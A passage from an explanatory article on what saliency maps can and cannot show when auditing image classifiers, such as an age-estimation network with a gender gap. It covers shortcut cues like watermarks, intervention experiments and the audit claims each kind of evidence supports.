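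### When changing the use changes the errors

In some real networks, a difference in use seems to produce unequal errors. Achara and colleagues used their region scores to weaken the hair-colour classifier's features in places associated with gender and strengthen those in places associated with the task. They measured accuracy in the worst-performing of the four groups defined by gender and hair colour. As a control, they moved the scores to the wrong places.

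| Network and task | Unchanged | Scores in the right places | Scores in the wrong places |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, hair colour | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| Inception v3, hair colour | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| ResNet-50, chest X-rays | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| Inception v3, chest X-rays | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

ResNet-50 improved greatly on hair colour, while putting the same scores in the wrong places made almost no difference on average. This is good evidence that the scores located something responsible for the errors. As with the later version of the method, part of the improvement may have come from strengthening the hair regions. The chest X-ray results were much weaker, possibly because the relevant evidence was not in the same place in every image.

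A network can also use a cue without depending on it. Achtibat and colleagues found that a map for a photograph of a safe highlighted a watermark. They switched off up to 20 of the filters that responded most to the watermark, one after another, and found that it had helped the network recognise the safe but was not decisive. A map of an age prediction could highlight make-up even if removing the make-up would hardly change the estimate.

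### What maps do well

Saliency maps take little compute and don't require knowing anyone's true age. An auditor with access to the network can look through maps of thousands of faces before deciding which edits or annotations are worth paying for.

Saliency maps are also useful for suggesting hypotheses. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes SpRAy, a method that sorts many maps into clusters so that a person can look for distinct strategies the network uses. In their later work on shortcut groups, Achara and colleagues found that error rates differed between clusters of maps, and they could use the clusters to pick out subsets containing a large share of the network's errors. An age auditor could start with such a subset and check what its photographs have in common.

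Maps are most convincing when they expose gross faults. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a COVID-19 dataset in which most positive X-rays came from one hospital and had its watermark. A map that highlights the watermark suggests a serious problem no matter which property of the watermark the network responds to, because none of them is evidence of disease. The same applies to an age network that relies on the background or clothing, as one of Lapuschkin and colleagues' classifiers often seemed to do.

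Error rates do not always reveal such faults. The *Reproducibility study* points out that test images often contain the same accidental associations as the training images, so a network that relies on them still appears accurate. People may also overlook these faults. Achtibat and colleagues traced one filter that responded to watermarks and found that the network used it to recognise several classes, including whistles, mops and screws. Many of the watermarks were hard to see.

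The choice of map still matters. In a separate experiment, Achtibat and colleagues asked people whether a black border around an image had affected a network's prediction. With Grad-CAM, participants were right 74.9% of the time when the border had affected the prediction and 52.6% when it had not. With Integrated Gradients, they were right 53.7% and 49.7% of the time, close to guessing, although these participants were the most confident. Participants were most accurate with the researchers' own method, at 89.1% and 72.6%.

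*ExSum* also argues that people naturally generalise from individual maps. Someone who sees a watermark highlighted in a few images tends to conclude that the network relies on it wherever it appears. An auditor should therefore check whether the pattern holds across many photographs, then cover the suspected region and see whether the predictions change. The second step matters even when the fault looks obvious, because maps often highlighted tags that normal networks ignored.

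### What an audit report may claim

An audit report should match each claim to the evidence behind it. For example, a report on a gap between women and men could use the following wording:

| Evidence | Justified claim | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Errors for people of similar ages | "The network overestimates women's ages by two years more than men's." | Any cause of the gap |
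| Unchecked maps | "The maps highlight the eyes, so we will test make-up and glasses." | The network relies on the eyes |
| Maps that pass randomisation and deletion tests | "The eye region affects the estimates for these photographs." | Make-up around the eyes affects them |
| A group difference that persists after matching and exceeds that for shuffled labels | "The maps differ between women and men in comparable photographs." | The difference explains the errors |
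| Edits to one property, with control edits | "Adding eye make-up raises the estimates by 1.5 years." | Make-up explains the gap |
| Edits, data on how common the property is, and a smaller gap after its removal | "Eye make-up accounts for about 0.9 years of the gap." | The gap is unjustified |

The figure of 0.9 years assumes that 60% of the women and none of the men wear eye make-up, and that the make-up adds 1.5 years to each wearer's estimated age. Removing the make-up from the photographs should therefore reduce the gap from 2 years to about 1.1 years. If the gap stays at 2 years, the explanation should be withdrawn from the report, even if the maps clearly highlight the eyes.

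The report should also state which error it refers to. If the network would otherwise underestimate women's ages by two years, make-up that adds 1.5 years to the estimates makes them more accurate. The same edit would still show a real effect of make-up on the network, but the make-up would be reducing the error instead of causing it.
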